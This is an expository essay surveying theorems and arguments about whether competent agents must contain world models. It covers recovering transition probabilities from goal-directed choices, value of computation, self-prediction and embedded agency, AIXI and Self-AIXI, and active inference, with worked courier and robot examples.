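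The environment in the 2025 theorem has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities are fixed, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent is a deterministic policy that takes in a goal and the history so far and outputs an action. A goal is one sequence of sub-goals or several alternative sequences. Each sub-goal must be met now, at the next step or eventually. The goal's *depth* $n$ is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot might have the goal of either repairing a machine, which takes many steps in order, or finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

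The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a *failure rate* $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best that any policy could achieve. With $\delta=0.2$, it must succeed at least 40% of the time at a task where the best possible rate is 50%. Write $P$ for the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem is that the policy determines an estimate $\hat P$ with

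$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof is a procedure for finding $\hat P$. For example, a robot might know a building with a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. An investigator who doesn't know this figure can learn it by offering the robot bets.

1. The investigator chooses a number of tries $N$ and a threshold $r$.
2. The robot's goal is either to turn left and then push the door $N$ times with at most $r$ successes, or to turn right and then push it $N$ times with more than $r$ successes. Between pushes it must return to the closed door, but it can take as long as it likes.
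3. The investigator notes only whether the robot's first action is to turn left or right.
4. The investigator repeats the question with higher values of $r$ until the robot switches from right to left. The estimate is this $r$ divided by $N$.

The robot never has to push the door during this procedure. Each push would succeed independently with probability $P$, so the number of successes $X$ has a binomial distribution that the robot can't influence. It can only pick the bet that is more likely to win, and its first action commits it to one.

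With ten tries, the chance of at most six successes is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%. An optimal robot therefore turns right when $r$ is 6 and left when $r$ is 7, and the estimate is $7/10$, which is exactly right. A robot with $\delta=0.5$ may choose the worse bet if it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It may do so at $r=6$ (35% against 65%) and at $r=7$ (38% against 62%), but not at $r=5$ (15% against 85%) or at $r=8$. It must therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate is between 0.6 and 0.8, within 0.1 of the true value.

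In general, when the agent switches at $r$, both $P(X\le r)$ and $P(X\ge r)$ must be at least $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$. This means that $r$ can't be far out in either tail of the distribution. A one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from an average, then gives

$$|r-NP|\le\sqrt{\frac{NP(1-P)}{1-\delta}}.$$

Dividing by $N$ gives the error in the estimate. A goal with $N$ tries has depth $n=2N+1$, because the first turn is one sub-goal and each try adds two, one for getting to the door to push it and one for what happens next. Substituting $N=(n-1)/2$ gives the bound in the theorem.

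For the sticky door and a failure rate of 0.2, the bound is about 0.16 with ten tries (depth 21) and 0.016 with a thousand (depth 2,001). Even a robot that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could reveals $P$ to within 0.046 at the greater depth. This is because a thousand pushes will almost certainly produce close to 700 successes, so a robot that bet on at most 600 would practically never succeed and would fail to meet even this low standard.

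The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If the door opened on only 1% of pushes, then with fifty tries (depth 101) and $\delta=0.2$ the bound would be about 0.016, which is larger than the probability being estimated. The chance of no successes in fifty tries is about 60%, so even an optimal robot would turn left at $r=0$, and the estimate would be 0, the same as for a door that never opens.

### What the experiments test

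Richens and colleagues tried this in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They used a simpler set of bets, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. If a door opens 20% of the time, one success is slightly less likely than seven failures in a row (21%) but more likely than eight (17%). If an optimal agent prefers seven failures to one success, and one success to eight failures, the probability that the door opens must be between about 0.188 and 0.203.

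The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. With 500 steps and goals of depth 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171. With 10,000 steps and depth 600, it was 0.031. Deeper goals helped much less when the agent had little experience, and at 500 steps the error never fell below 0.155. One would expect this, since testing an agent on deeper goals can't recover knowledge it doesn't have.

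Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition for any useful $\delta$. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and their error fell as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem would suggest. This matters because a realistic agent is unlikely to be competent at every goal up to some depth.

However, all the agents were model-based, meaning that each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and then planned with them. The recovery algorithm had no access to these estimates, so the experiments fairly test whether it can find a model from behaviour alone. They are not evidence that agents trained without an explicit model have acquired one. For that claim, the paper relies on its theorem and on other researchers' studies of what neural networks represent internally.

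### What kind of model this is

The model in the theorem may be only implicit in the policy, and the agent doesn't have to use it to plan. A huge table that listed the right first action for every goal would pass the test, even though looking up an entry involves no prediction. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) titled the conference version of the paper *General agents need world models*, but "contain" seems the better verb, because "need" suggests that the agent consults the model when it acts.

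The result goes further than Savage's theorem, whose probability function need not fit the facts. The recovered model has to be approximately true because the agent has to actually achieve its goals. If one assumes instead that the agent chooses well given its own beliefs, the same algorithm recovers those beliefs, whether or not they are true. An agent that knows its environment well but plans badly may fail at too many goals for the algorithm to recover what it knows from its choices.

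No comparable result holds for agents that only look one step ahead. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is optimal for every goal to be reached at the next step. It has to know which action is most likely to reach any given set of states, but not how likely that action is to succeed. Its choices put no limits on the probability of any one transition, because they always fit a world in which all actions work equally well, and in that world the probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

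The theorem also concerns agents that are already competent, however they became so. The recovery algorithm looks only at an agent's first action, before it has explored. A newcomer to the building might find out about the door within minutes and then do very well, but it would have to choose its bet before finding out. It would fail the theorem's standard of competence, so the theorem doesn't show that it arrived with a model. The theorem is therefore compatible with a courier who tries the bridge and learns from the result.

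*General agents contain world models* concludes that there is "no model-free path" to general agents, and that training one is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. This seems right as a claim about what information an agent must learn in the environments that the theorem covers. It means that an agent can't become good at many long tasks there without learning how its world works. It doesn't follow that engineers should build the model as a separate component.

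### Randomness and hidden states

The theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. The proof for random policies requires a failure rate below one half, because a robot could otherwise choose its bet by tossing a coin and then play it perfectly. It would achieve at least half the best possible success rate on every question, but nobody could learn anything about the door from its first action.

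Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. In the original proof, a goal such as "exactly seven successes in ten" stands for 120 sequences, one for each possible order of successes and failures. Cifuentes proves that bets with just two alternatives, a run of successes or a run of failures, are enough for deterministic agents. The error then shrinks in proportion to $\log n/n$ as the depth $n$ grows, faster than the original $1/\sqrt n$.

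The extension to hidden states is odder, because it holds even if the agent sees the same thing in every state and so can never tell whether it has reached its goal. Because there is no time limit, moving at random is then as good as any other way of getting back to the door. Only the first decision matters, and the agent has to know $P$ to make it. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the hidden state, and that it might fail if the agent is penalized for being slow. It is hard to interpret competence at goals when the agent can't tell whether it has achieved them.

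Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* gives an extension that is closer to the ordinary idea of a world model. A POMDP is an environment whose state the agent can't fully see. Goyal and Yadav assume that an investigator can reset the environment, recreate the same history and question the agent again. An agent that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals must then encode a model of what it will observe. The resets can be approximate. Accepting histories that leave the agent with roughly the same beliefs adds only a small, bounded error and exponentially reduces the data needed.

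### An agent with a single goal

All of these results concern agents that can pursue many goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask how much the best policy for just one goal reveals. In an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions (here $n$ is not a depth), the answer is exactly

$$n\log_2 m\ \text{bits}.$$

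The goal can be to maximise any reward that varies from state to state. It makes no difference whether the agent adds up its reward over a fixed period, discounts later rewards or maximises the long-run average.

The proof relies on symmetry. A deterministic policy that depends only on the current state picks one of $m$ actions in each of $n$ states, so there are $m^n$ such policies. Suppose every set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand. Swapping the labels of two actions in a state turns a world where one policy is best into a world where another is, so each policy is best in an equal share of possible worlds. Ties have zero probability, so learning which policy is best narrows the possible worlds to one of $m^n$ equal parts, which gives $\log_2 m^n=n\log_2 m$ bits of information.

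With 20 states and 5 actions, an optimal policy gives about 46 bits of information about the environment, which is very little compared with the environment's 1,900 independent transition probabilities. An agent with one goal could manage with a model that is accurate only where that goal requires it. But writing the policy out as a table also takes about 46 bits, so every part of the policy is informative. Even a taped switch, which takes the same action everywhere, gives some information about the weather, but only to someone who already knows that it is the best possible controller.

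The formula still applies to an agent that cares only about the next step, as long as the agent might start in any state. This is compatible with the result that such an agent's choices put no limits on any individual transition probability. If we know that pushing works better than pulling, we can rule out many combinations of probabilities, but we still don't know how well pushing works. Harwood and colleagues' result covers only exactly optimal, deterministic policies without memory, and they leave open how much a nearly optimal policy would reveal.

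### From competence to training

These theorems make it hard to believe that a general agent could succeed while knowing little about how its world works. They don't show that it must acquire this knowledge and the ability to pursue goals through one training objective. The agents in Richens and colleagues' experiments are counterexamples, because they learned their transition probabilities from random movement before receiving any goal, then worked out a plan for each goal they received. If an agent trained only on reward reached the same competence, the same bets would also recover a model from it, so recovering a model doesn't show whether the information came from a prediction loss or a reward.

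## Whether predicting well requires decisions

Richens and colleagues proved that one can recover a world model from an agent that is good at pursuing goals. It is less clear whether a system has to make decisions to become very good at predicting. One argument that it does is that a predictor with limited resources can't observe everything or work everything out, so it has to choose what to observe and what to work out. Another argument applies to predictors that also act, because part of what they have to predict is their own behaviour.

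### Choosing what to observe

Suppose an engineer wants to find the heaviest parcel a drone can lift, which is somewhere between 0 and 10 kg. Each test flight shows only whether the drone can lift a given load. If the engineer picks loads at random, then after $n$ flights the nearest tested load on either side of the limit is typically about $10/n$ kg away, so finding the limit to within 10 g takes about 1,000 flights. If the engineer instead starts at 5 kg and always tests the middle of the remaining range, each flight halves the range, and ten flights narrow it to just under 10 g.

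Machine-learning researchers call this *active learning*. The engineer interprets each flight the same way in both cases, so the whole saving comes from choosing which flights to make.

The number of flights saved by choosing which loads to test depends on the problem. Suppose the drone can lift every load in the range except those in an unknown band 10 g wide, which make its frame shake. A successful flight rules out only loads close to the one tested. Working through the range in 10 g steps takes about 500 flights on average to hit the band, and testing random loads takes about 1,000, so choosing only halves the number of flights. The saving also matters less when data are plentiful, as for a system that learns from a vast archive of text and can waste most of it.

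It is also debatable whether testing the midpoint amounts to goal pursuit. A machine could follow the rule without estimating what information a flight would provide, much as the tic-tac-toe table gives good moves without calculating them. If heavy loads began to wreck drones, the rule would still pick the midpoint, while an agent that weighed information against broken drones would start with lighter loads. The example therefore shows that someone has to choose the observations well, but a designer could do this in advance by choosing the rule. This is harder when nobody knows beforehand what a good series of observations would look like.

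### Choosing what to compute

A predictor that has all the data it needs still can't draw every conclusion from them. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess has, in principle, enough information to predict who will win from any position, but not enough time to work it out.

In the late 1980s Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each computation as an action with a value of its own. Let $\hat Q(a)$ be the agent's present estimate of how good action $a$ is, and let $\hat Q_c(a)$ be what the estimate will be after computation $c$. The agent doesn't know $\hat Q_c$ yet, but it may have some idea of how far $c$ is likely to move its estimates. The value of the computation is then

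$$\mathrm{VOC}(c)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \hat Q_c(a)\Big]-\max_a \hat Q(a)-\mathrm{cost}(c).$$

This is how much better the agent expects its choice to be after thinking, less the cost of the delay.

Suppose the courier, with one day's work to do, still thinks that the road succeeds 60% of the time and that the bridge has a 50% chance of being open. They could spend an hour piecing together what they remember about the bridge. If this will move their estimate to either 80% or 20%, with equal chances, they will take the bridge in the first case and the road in the second. They will then deliver an average of 0.7 parcels instead of 0.6, a gain of 0.1 parcels, not counting the time spent. If it can only move their estimate to 55% or 45%, they will take the road anyway and gain nothing from the hour.

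A forecaster with the same beliefs who cares only about accuracy would value the two hours differently than the courier does. Suppose the forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for open, 0 for closed). A well-calibrated forecast of $p$ then has an expected penalty of $p(1-p)$. The more informative hour reduces this from 0.25 to 0.16, and the less informative one reduces it to 0.2475, which is still a small improvement. A forecaster with plenty of time would therefore do calculations that the courier would rightly skip.

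The argument from limited resources shows that a limited predictor needs some way of choosing its computations. One good way is to choose those expected to improve its accuracy. This is goal pursuit, but the goal is accuracy, and the predictor needs neither information about whether any parcel arrives nor a preference that one does. It does need a specification of the questions its accuracy will be measured on, because if it were scored on whatever questions it chose, it could do well by choosing only easy ones.

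An agent with an outer goal, such as delivering parcels, wastes time when it thinks only for the sake of accuracy. For example, a courier might spend an hour refining a forecast that can't affect the route. Reward-free exploration similarly requires extra observations. In both cases, the goal helps the agent decide where accuracy is useful, although the agent could do without this help with enough time and data.

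Choosing computations also takes computation, and choosing how to choose them takes more. Russell and Wefald avoided this regress by approximation. For example, their agent can value each computation by assuming it will act immediately afterwards. This takes little computation but is sometimes wrong, because two computations may be valuable only together. If one hour's thought can raise the bridge's chances to 55% at most, and a second hour can then raise them to 65%, the courier may not think either hour worthwhile until the other is done.

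Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on learning theory for AI alignment, has sketched an agent that learns which computations are worth running. The agent is a reinforcement learner connected to a computer, on which it can run any program for a limited time. Suppose it has to cross a tidal ford. A simulation of the tides may be short to write down but slow to run, while a tide table is long but quick to consult. The agent might need only a few observations to confirm that the simulation is right, but running it at the water's edge would take too long. Learning the whole table by watching the sea would take years. The agent could instead run the simulation overnight, when it is otherwise idle, and have the table ready by morning. Kosoy calls the idea half-baked and has not worked out the details. Her agent chooses programs to increase its ordinary reward, but it could just as well use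 the computer to improve its forecasts.

### Trial and error with thoughts

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who bases much of his work on the brain, makes the stronger claim that hard problems require a thinker to learn by trial and error which thoughts to think. He once hoped that a system trained only to predict could become capable enough to help solve AI alignment, but he lost confidence in this partly because he came to hold that view.

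Byrnes describes the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, as holding many small pieces of predictive model. A piece becomes more prominent if its predictions are correct or if it leads to reward. Without the effect of reward, he argues, the brain could no longer choose between hypotheses that make themselves true. For example, if the hypothesis "I will move my arm" is connected to the arm's muscles, the brain will be right whether it predicts that the arm will move or stay still.

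Someone who wants a pure predictor might accept that it can't learn to move arms, but Byrnes argues that it can't learn to direct its thinking either, for the same reason. The predictions "When I face this kind of problem, I will break it into parts" and "When I face this kind of problem, I will give up" can each make themselves true, so accuracy doesn't favour either one. The system won't learn to break problems down, brainstorm and abandon dead ends unless something rewards the habits that work. Byrnes accepts that a predictor needs no reward to produce answers that come to mind at once, and he allows that he may be wrong about the harder ones.

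He has defended the intuition with a thought experiment. Suppose you have a week to come up with a good new experiment in AI. You can spend it reading AI papers in a random order, looking at each word for exactly one second, or you can read what you like, reread what confuses you, and stop to think. Nearly everyone would expect to do much better with the second option.

A critic of Byrnes agreed that a person should take the second option, but doubted that much about machines follows from this. The critic thought that the best way at the time to get an AI system to suggest good experiments was to use most of the computing power to train it to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and a small part for reinforcement learning afterwards. Byrnes replied that the person in his example is permanently smarter at the end of the week, whereas a language model that reasons about a problem has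 only filled up its working memory. The critic thought that developers could usually train the results back into the model.

Later results favour Byrnes on one point, since trial and error with thoughts can evidently add a great deal to what a predictor has learned from text. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that reinforcement learning on a language model's written reasoning raised its score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model was rewarded mainly for correct final answers. The result doesn't show that prediction alone could never reach that score, and the model had already learned most of its mathematics from text.

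Even if Byrnes is entirely right, it does not follow that a capable predictor needs an outer goal. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers, and that was enough to make some lines of thought better than others. His argument implies that a very capable predictor needs training that rewards useful thinking, but it leaves open whether the same reward should also adjust the system's beliefs about the world. In practice, though, a system that has learned to plan its own thinking has learned something about planning in general, and it may be hard to be sure that it will apply this only to its thoughts.

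Byrnes's argument is different from the argument that a predictor must be able to plan because it may have to predict planners, such as chess masters. In the chess case, the goal belongs to the player whose moves the system is predicting, whereas Byrnes's argument applies even if the system is predicting the weather.

### Predictions that choose themselves

As with moving an arm, any agent that predicts its own actions may have more than one forecast that would come true if it believed it. Suppose someone goes for a run exactly when they believe they are more than 50% likely to go. They will go if they are certain they will, and stay at home if they are certain they won't. Both forecasts are perfectly accurate, so training for accuracy can't show which is better.

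A comment on *Believing In*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes this pair of stable forecasts and concludes that an agent needs something besides probability and utility to carry out its plans. The comment calls it "steam", a quantity attached to a plan that changes as the agent does or fails to do what the plan requires. This extra quantity may be unnecessary, because an ordinary planner compares going with staying and picks the one it prefers, without first predicting which it will do.

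*On decision-prediction fixed points* suggests that predicting and deciding coincide in the limit. An agent that models its own thoughts well enough to know what it will do has to work through its reasons for doing it, and by the end it has made the decision. Conversely, someone without weakness of will correctly predicts their next action by deciding on it.

That seems right about the result but not about how the agent reaches it. Modelling its own deliberation leads an agent to a good decision only if that deliberation compares the outcomes. If the agent only asks itself "What am I going to do?", either answer will turn out to be accurate, as with the runner. So an agent that predicts itself still needs its goal to choose between the answers. This conclusion is stronger than that of the argument from limited resources, because it means that accuracy can't replace the outer goal for an agent's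 own choices.

### An exchange about planning

In a discussion on LessWrong, people largely agree about all this and still disagree about separation. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, describes getting out of bed by putting an image of himself getting up into what he experiences as his pending motor plan, and letting it go through to his muscles. He says it would be a mistake to describe his methods as deciding what to expect, because that would break the barrier between beliefs and plans. He therefore rejects the reading that the image is a prediction that brings itself about, as in active inference, a theory of the brain that uses one score for both prediction and action.

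In the comments he goes further and calls prediction and planning "incredibly distinct as structures of cognitive work". He accepts that the human brain reuses some of its predictive machinery to send control signals, but attributes this to bad design, like the body's use of a highly reactive waste product as a chemical signal. He compares theories that add the two together to a town sign that lists the town's elevation, population and founding year and then gives their total.

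Another comment describes a computer that simulates many ways of landing a rocket, picks one that ends well, and then steers the rocket to match it. Someone replied that this is just planning. The same simulated landing could serve as a forecast or a plan. If the rocket drifts off course, a forecaster should update the simulation, while a controller should steer the rocket back. A system would have to keep track of which one it was doing to be useful at either.

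The main reply to Yudkowsky, apparently by Anna Salamon, agrees with him about an agent that has only a few hypotheses and actions to consider. It disagrees about plans with many parts, and gives the example of writing a blog post. The writer can't compare every possible string of characters, so they consider the parts separately: whether to aim at readers like Alice or readers like Bob, whether to include idea X, whether to open with a joke. To judge whether to write for Alice, the writer needs to predict whether the post will contain X, but when they consider X itself, they have to stop predicting and decide whether to include it.

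Suppose a post for Alice is worth 10 with idea X and 0 without it, while a post for Bob is worth 2 with X and 6 without it. If the writer expects to include X with probability $p$, the expected value is $10p$ for Alice's post and $6-4p$ for Bob's. With $p=0.5$, these are 5 and 4, so the writer chooses Alice, then includes X, and gets 10. With $p=0.3$, they are 3 and 4.8, so the writer chooses Bob, then leaves X out, and gets 6. In both plans the choice of reader and the choice about X suit each other, but the second plan is worse, and the writer arrived at it because of a guess about their own later choice.

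A writer who compared all four combinations would find the best one without having to predict their own choices. But twenty yes-or-no choices make over a million combinations, and a real post involves far more than twenty choices. Another reply, probably by the researcher who posts as TsviBT, describes the result as a network of loops in which decisions depend on predictions of other decisions. It adds that the problem won't go away as agents become more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is also harder to predict. The loops also arise when deciding what to think about. If a programmer is going to attempt an ambitious version of a project, they should redesign its data structures first, but whether to attempt that version may depend on what they would learn from working on the design.

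Salamon's example makes a convincing case that a limited agent can't finish its predictions before it starts to plan, but it doesn't show that predicting and planning are the same operation. The writer benefits from knowing whether "the post will contain X" is a guess about a choice still to be made or the choice itself. The bad outcome above came from treating the guess as the choice. The writer could also go back and ask what would be best if X went in after all. So Yudkowsky is right that predicting and planning involve different kinds of question, though a limited agent has to keep switching between them, as Salamon says.

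Salamon (2024), in *Believing In*, also distinguishes predicting something from "believing in" it, which means investing in it. Whether snow would be welcome tomorrow has no bearing on how likely it is, but whether a new bakery would be a good thing to have matters very much to Bob's decision about putting his savings into it. He can believe in the bakery wholeheartedly and still give an honest estimate of its chances. In the exchange with Yudkowsky, Salamon suggests that even "believing in" atoms may be partly an investment, since it takes effort to build and maintain a way of thinking that includes them. As in the argument from limited resources, a thinker has to choose which concepts to work with, but can't choose whether a prediction made with them comes true.

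### AIXI and its missing self

The best-known formal model of a general agent avoids self-prediction altogether. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. At each step $t$ it takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$. It cares about its total reward up to some final step $m$, and chooses

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

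The last sum is the predictor. Each $q$ is a computer program that might describe the environment. A universal computer $U$ runs it with the agent's actions as input, and the program counts only if it outputs exactly the percepts in question, including all those the agent has already received. A program of length $\ell(q)$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a program ten bits longer than another has about a thousandth of its weight. AIXI therefore expects its world to follow the simplest rules that fit its experience.

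The rest of the formula is the planner. It works backwards from the last step, averaging over percepts, which the agent can't control, and maximising over the actions it chooses. The courier's calculation for a two-day job had the same form. It averaged over whether the bridge would turn out to be open, then assumed the courier would take the better route on the second day. AIXI accounts for the value of exploration in the same way, with no separate bonus for learning.

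In AIXI, prediction and goal pursuit are about as separate as they could be. Replacing the total reward with any other function of the percepts would leave the predictor unchanged. AIXI also never assigns probabilities to its own actions. They are inputs to the predictor, and the planner assumes that every future action will be the best one available. It can do this because it can search through every possible plan, which the writer of the blog post couldn't do.

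Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that this works only for an agent that stands outside its world. Their example of such an agent is Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through a screen, affects it only through a controller, and can hold all of it in his head. Emmy, by contrast, lives in the real world. She is smaller than the world she has to model and made of the same material, and her choices are facts about that world. AIXI is like Alexei. It considers only environments that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI, so none of the environments it considers can contain an AIXI.

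### The trouble with knowing what you will do

Emmy has to know what would happen if she took actions that she isn't going to take. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with a choice between a \$5 note and a \$10 note. She only wants money, so she should take the \$10. But suppose she already knows that she will. The usual formula for the probability of an outcome given that she takes the \$5 is

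$$P(o\mid \$5)=\frac{P(o\text{ and }\$5)}{P(\$5)},$$

which is now zero divided by zero. The factored design of decision theory needs a value for $P(o\mid a)$ for every action, and perfect self-knowledge takes it away for all actions except one.

An agent that reasons by logical proof can do even worse. Suppose the agent knows its own program and searches for proofs about the result of each choice. If it proves that taking the \$5 leads to \$5 and taking the \$10 leads to \$0, it takes the \$5. If it finds no such proof, it takes the \$10. The statement to be proved sounds false, so one would expect the agent to find no proof of it.

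Now suppose the statement had a proof. Given enough time, the agent would find it and take the \$5. It would then be true that taking the \$5 leads to \$5. It would also be true that if the agent takes the \$10 it gets nothing, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. The agent can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that whenever one can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", one can prove the statement itself. So the proof exists, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the \$5.

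The agent has made no logical error, and thinking for longer doesn't help. Demski and Garrabrant show that a little uncertainty doesn't necessarily help either. They describe an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path. It could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and a malfunctioning agent would probably come to harm. So it concludes that going right is dangerous. This accurately predicts what will have happened if it ever goes right, but it is a bad reason for always going left.

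One remedy is to make the agent try every action occasionally, at random. If it meets similar choices often enough, it can then learn what each action leads to. This serves the same purpose as the random noise in Simchowitz and Foster's controller, but it doesn't help with a choice that comes only once.

Another approach is to give the agent better ways of reasoning about itself. Logical induction, developed by Garrabrant and colleagues, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that the agent hasn't had time to prove or disprove. These can include statements about what the agent's own program will do. TsviBT, in *All of TsviBT's Comments + Replies*, notes that in some cases agents built on logical induction learn sensible beliefs about their own actions and their consequences.

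These problems are a serious objection to an agent that predicts its action first and then decides whether to take it, but less of an objection to keeping prediction and decision separate. AIXI has no trouble with the \$5 and \$10 notes, because it treats its action as an input, without estimating how likely it is to take it. But an agent that is part of the world can't treat all its actions this way, because it has to predict any later choices it can't search through, and other people may act on their predictions of it.

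### Agents that predict their own actions

Catt, Grau-Moya, Hutter and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, describe a version of AIXI that does predict itself. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has one predictor $\xi$ for the environment and another, $\zeta$, for its own actions. The second is a weighted mixture of possible policies, and policies that gave a high probability to what the agent actually did gain weight. Leaving out any discount on later rewards, the value of taking action $a$ after history $h$ is

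$$Q(h,a)=\sum_{e}\xi(e\mid h,a)\Big[r+\sum_{a'}\zeta(a'\mid hae)\,Q(hae,a')\Big].$$

Self-AIXI maximises $Q$ only over its present action. For later actions, it averages over what it expects itself to do, whereas AIXI assumes that they will all be the best possible. As Self-AIXI chooses better actions, it learns to predict better actions, and these predictions improve its next choice. Catt and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions its behaviour converges to AIXI's, so learning to predict itself can replace a complete search over plans.

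The courier example shows why it needs assumptions. Suppose the job lasts two days and the courier believes that after trying the bridge, they will act on what they learn with probability $q$ and otherwise take the road out of habit. Trying the bridge is worth $0.5+0.8q+0.6(1-q)=1.1+0.2q$ parcels, compared with 1.2 for taking the road twice. If $q$ is below one half, they take the road, which gives them more evidence that they are the kind of person who takes the road. The courier could make the same choice for the same reason on every later job of this kind, and their forecasts would be accurate each time.

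Self-AIXI still has distinct processes for predicting and choosing. The final maximisation uses predictions of the agent's later actions, but not of the action it is about to take. Unlike in AIXI, however, the two processes are not independent. Self-AIXI's forecasts of its own behaviour depend on its past choices, and therefore on its goal, and its choices depend on those forecasts.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further by describing an agent with beliefs about whole universes that include it, rather than separate models of the environment and itself. The agent predicts its own actions along with its percepts. The motive is that other agents may be predicting its behavior, so it has to consider how they see it to predict them accurately.

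Treating its own choice as evidence about what others will do can change how an agent acts. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent that assigns a fixed probability $p$ to the other's cooperation expects $3p$ from cooperating and $4p+1$ from defecting, so it always defects. An agent that thinks the other player probably runs a similar program may treat its own choice as evidence of the other's. If it expects their choices to match 90% of the time, it expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. Meulemans and colleagues show that agents that predict themselves can cooperate in ways that are impossible for agents that treat themselves as separate from their environment.

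Many decision theorists wouldn't call this an improvement, because they hold that an agent should count only what its action causes, and one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. On that view, the agent in the example has confused a forecast with a reason for acting. But the agent keeps the payoffs separate from the probabilities in its calculation, and it still chooses by comparing two actions. Changing the payoffs would change the agent's choice, and therefore its forecasts of itself and of anyone it believes to be similar. One can still write down such an agent's world model and goal separately, but one can't work out everything the model should predict without knowing the goal.

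## One objective for both: active inference and control as inference

The agents described so far use one score for their predictions and another for their actions, even where each depends on the other. Some researchers hold that one score is enough, because an agent can treat its goals as predictions about itself and act to make them come true. On this view, the courier in some sense expects the parcel to arrive on time and takes the route that makes this happen. The best-known version is *active inference*, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed as a theory of the brain. Machine-learning researchers use a related method, *control as inference*, to derive algorithms.

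### Free energy

Active inference starts from surprise, $-\ln p(o)$, which is large when the agent's model gave an observation $o$ a low probability. To calculate it exactly, the agent would have to add up every hidden state $x$ that could have produced $o$, and there are usually too many. It therefore keeps an approximate belief $q(x)$ and works with the *variational free energy*:

$$F=\mathbb{E}_{q(x)}\big[\ln q(x)-\ln p(o,x)\big]=-\ln p(o)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(x)\,\|\,p(x\mid o)\big]$$

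The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the agent's belief is from the one Bayes' rule would give. It is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise, and the two are equal when the agent's belief matches the one from Bayes' rule.

Suppose the courier, who thinks the bridge is as likely to be open as closed, sees fresh tyre tracks leading to it. Tracks appear with probability 0.8 if the bridge is open and 0.2 if it is closed. If the courier still gives the bridge a 50% chance of being open, the free energy is 0.92. If they update to the correct 80%, it falls to 0.69, which is the surprise of seeing tracks. So far, minimizing free energy is only a way of doing approximate Bayesian inference.

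*Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) lists three ways an organism can reduce it: change its beliefs (perception), change the parameters of its model (learning), or change the world and so its observations (action). If someone's brain predicts that their hand is on a cup but their senses place it on the table, the brain can drop the prediction or move the hand. In this theory, a goal is a prediction that the agent acts on instead of dropping.

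### Scoring a plan

To plan, an agent needs a way to score the future observations it expects and a way to represent what it wants. Active inference represents what the agent wants as a probability distribution $\tilde p(o)$ that is high for the observations it prefers. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes preferred outcomes as prior beliefs. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020), Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley say that the agent asks which actions it would most probably have taken if it had reached its goals, rather than what it has to do to reach them.

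The score for an action is the *expected free energy*:

$$G(a)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid a)}\big[\ln\tilde p(o)\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid a)}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(x\mid o,a)\,\|\,q(x\mid a)\big]$$

The agent takes the action with the lowest $G$. The term with $\tilde p$ is a penalty for outcomes the agent doesn't prefer. The other term is the expected information gain, which is how far the agent expects the observation to move its beliefs about the hidden state. This term is subtracted, so expecting more information from an action lowers its $G$.

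On a single day, the courier's preferred probabilities are 0.9 for a parcel on time and 0.1 for a late one. The penalty is therefore $-\ln 0.9\approx0.11$ for an on-time parcel and $-\ln 0.1\approx2.30$ for a late one. The parcel arrives on time 60% of the time by road, but taking the road gives no information about the bridge. The bridge route has a one-half probability of being on time, and crossing the bridge reveals whether it is open, an information gain of $\ln 2\approx0.69$.

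| | Road | Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of outcomes | 0.98 | 1.20 |
| Expected information gain | 0 | 0.69 |
| Expected free energy | 0.98 | 0.51 |

The courier chooses the bridge, and would do so even on the last day of the job, when knowing about the bridge is of no further use and a reward maximiser would take the road.

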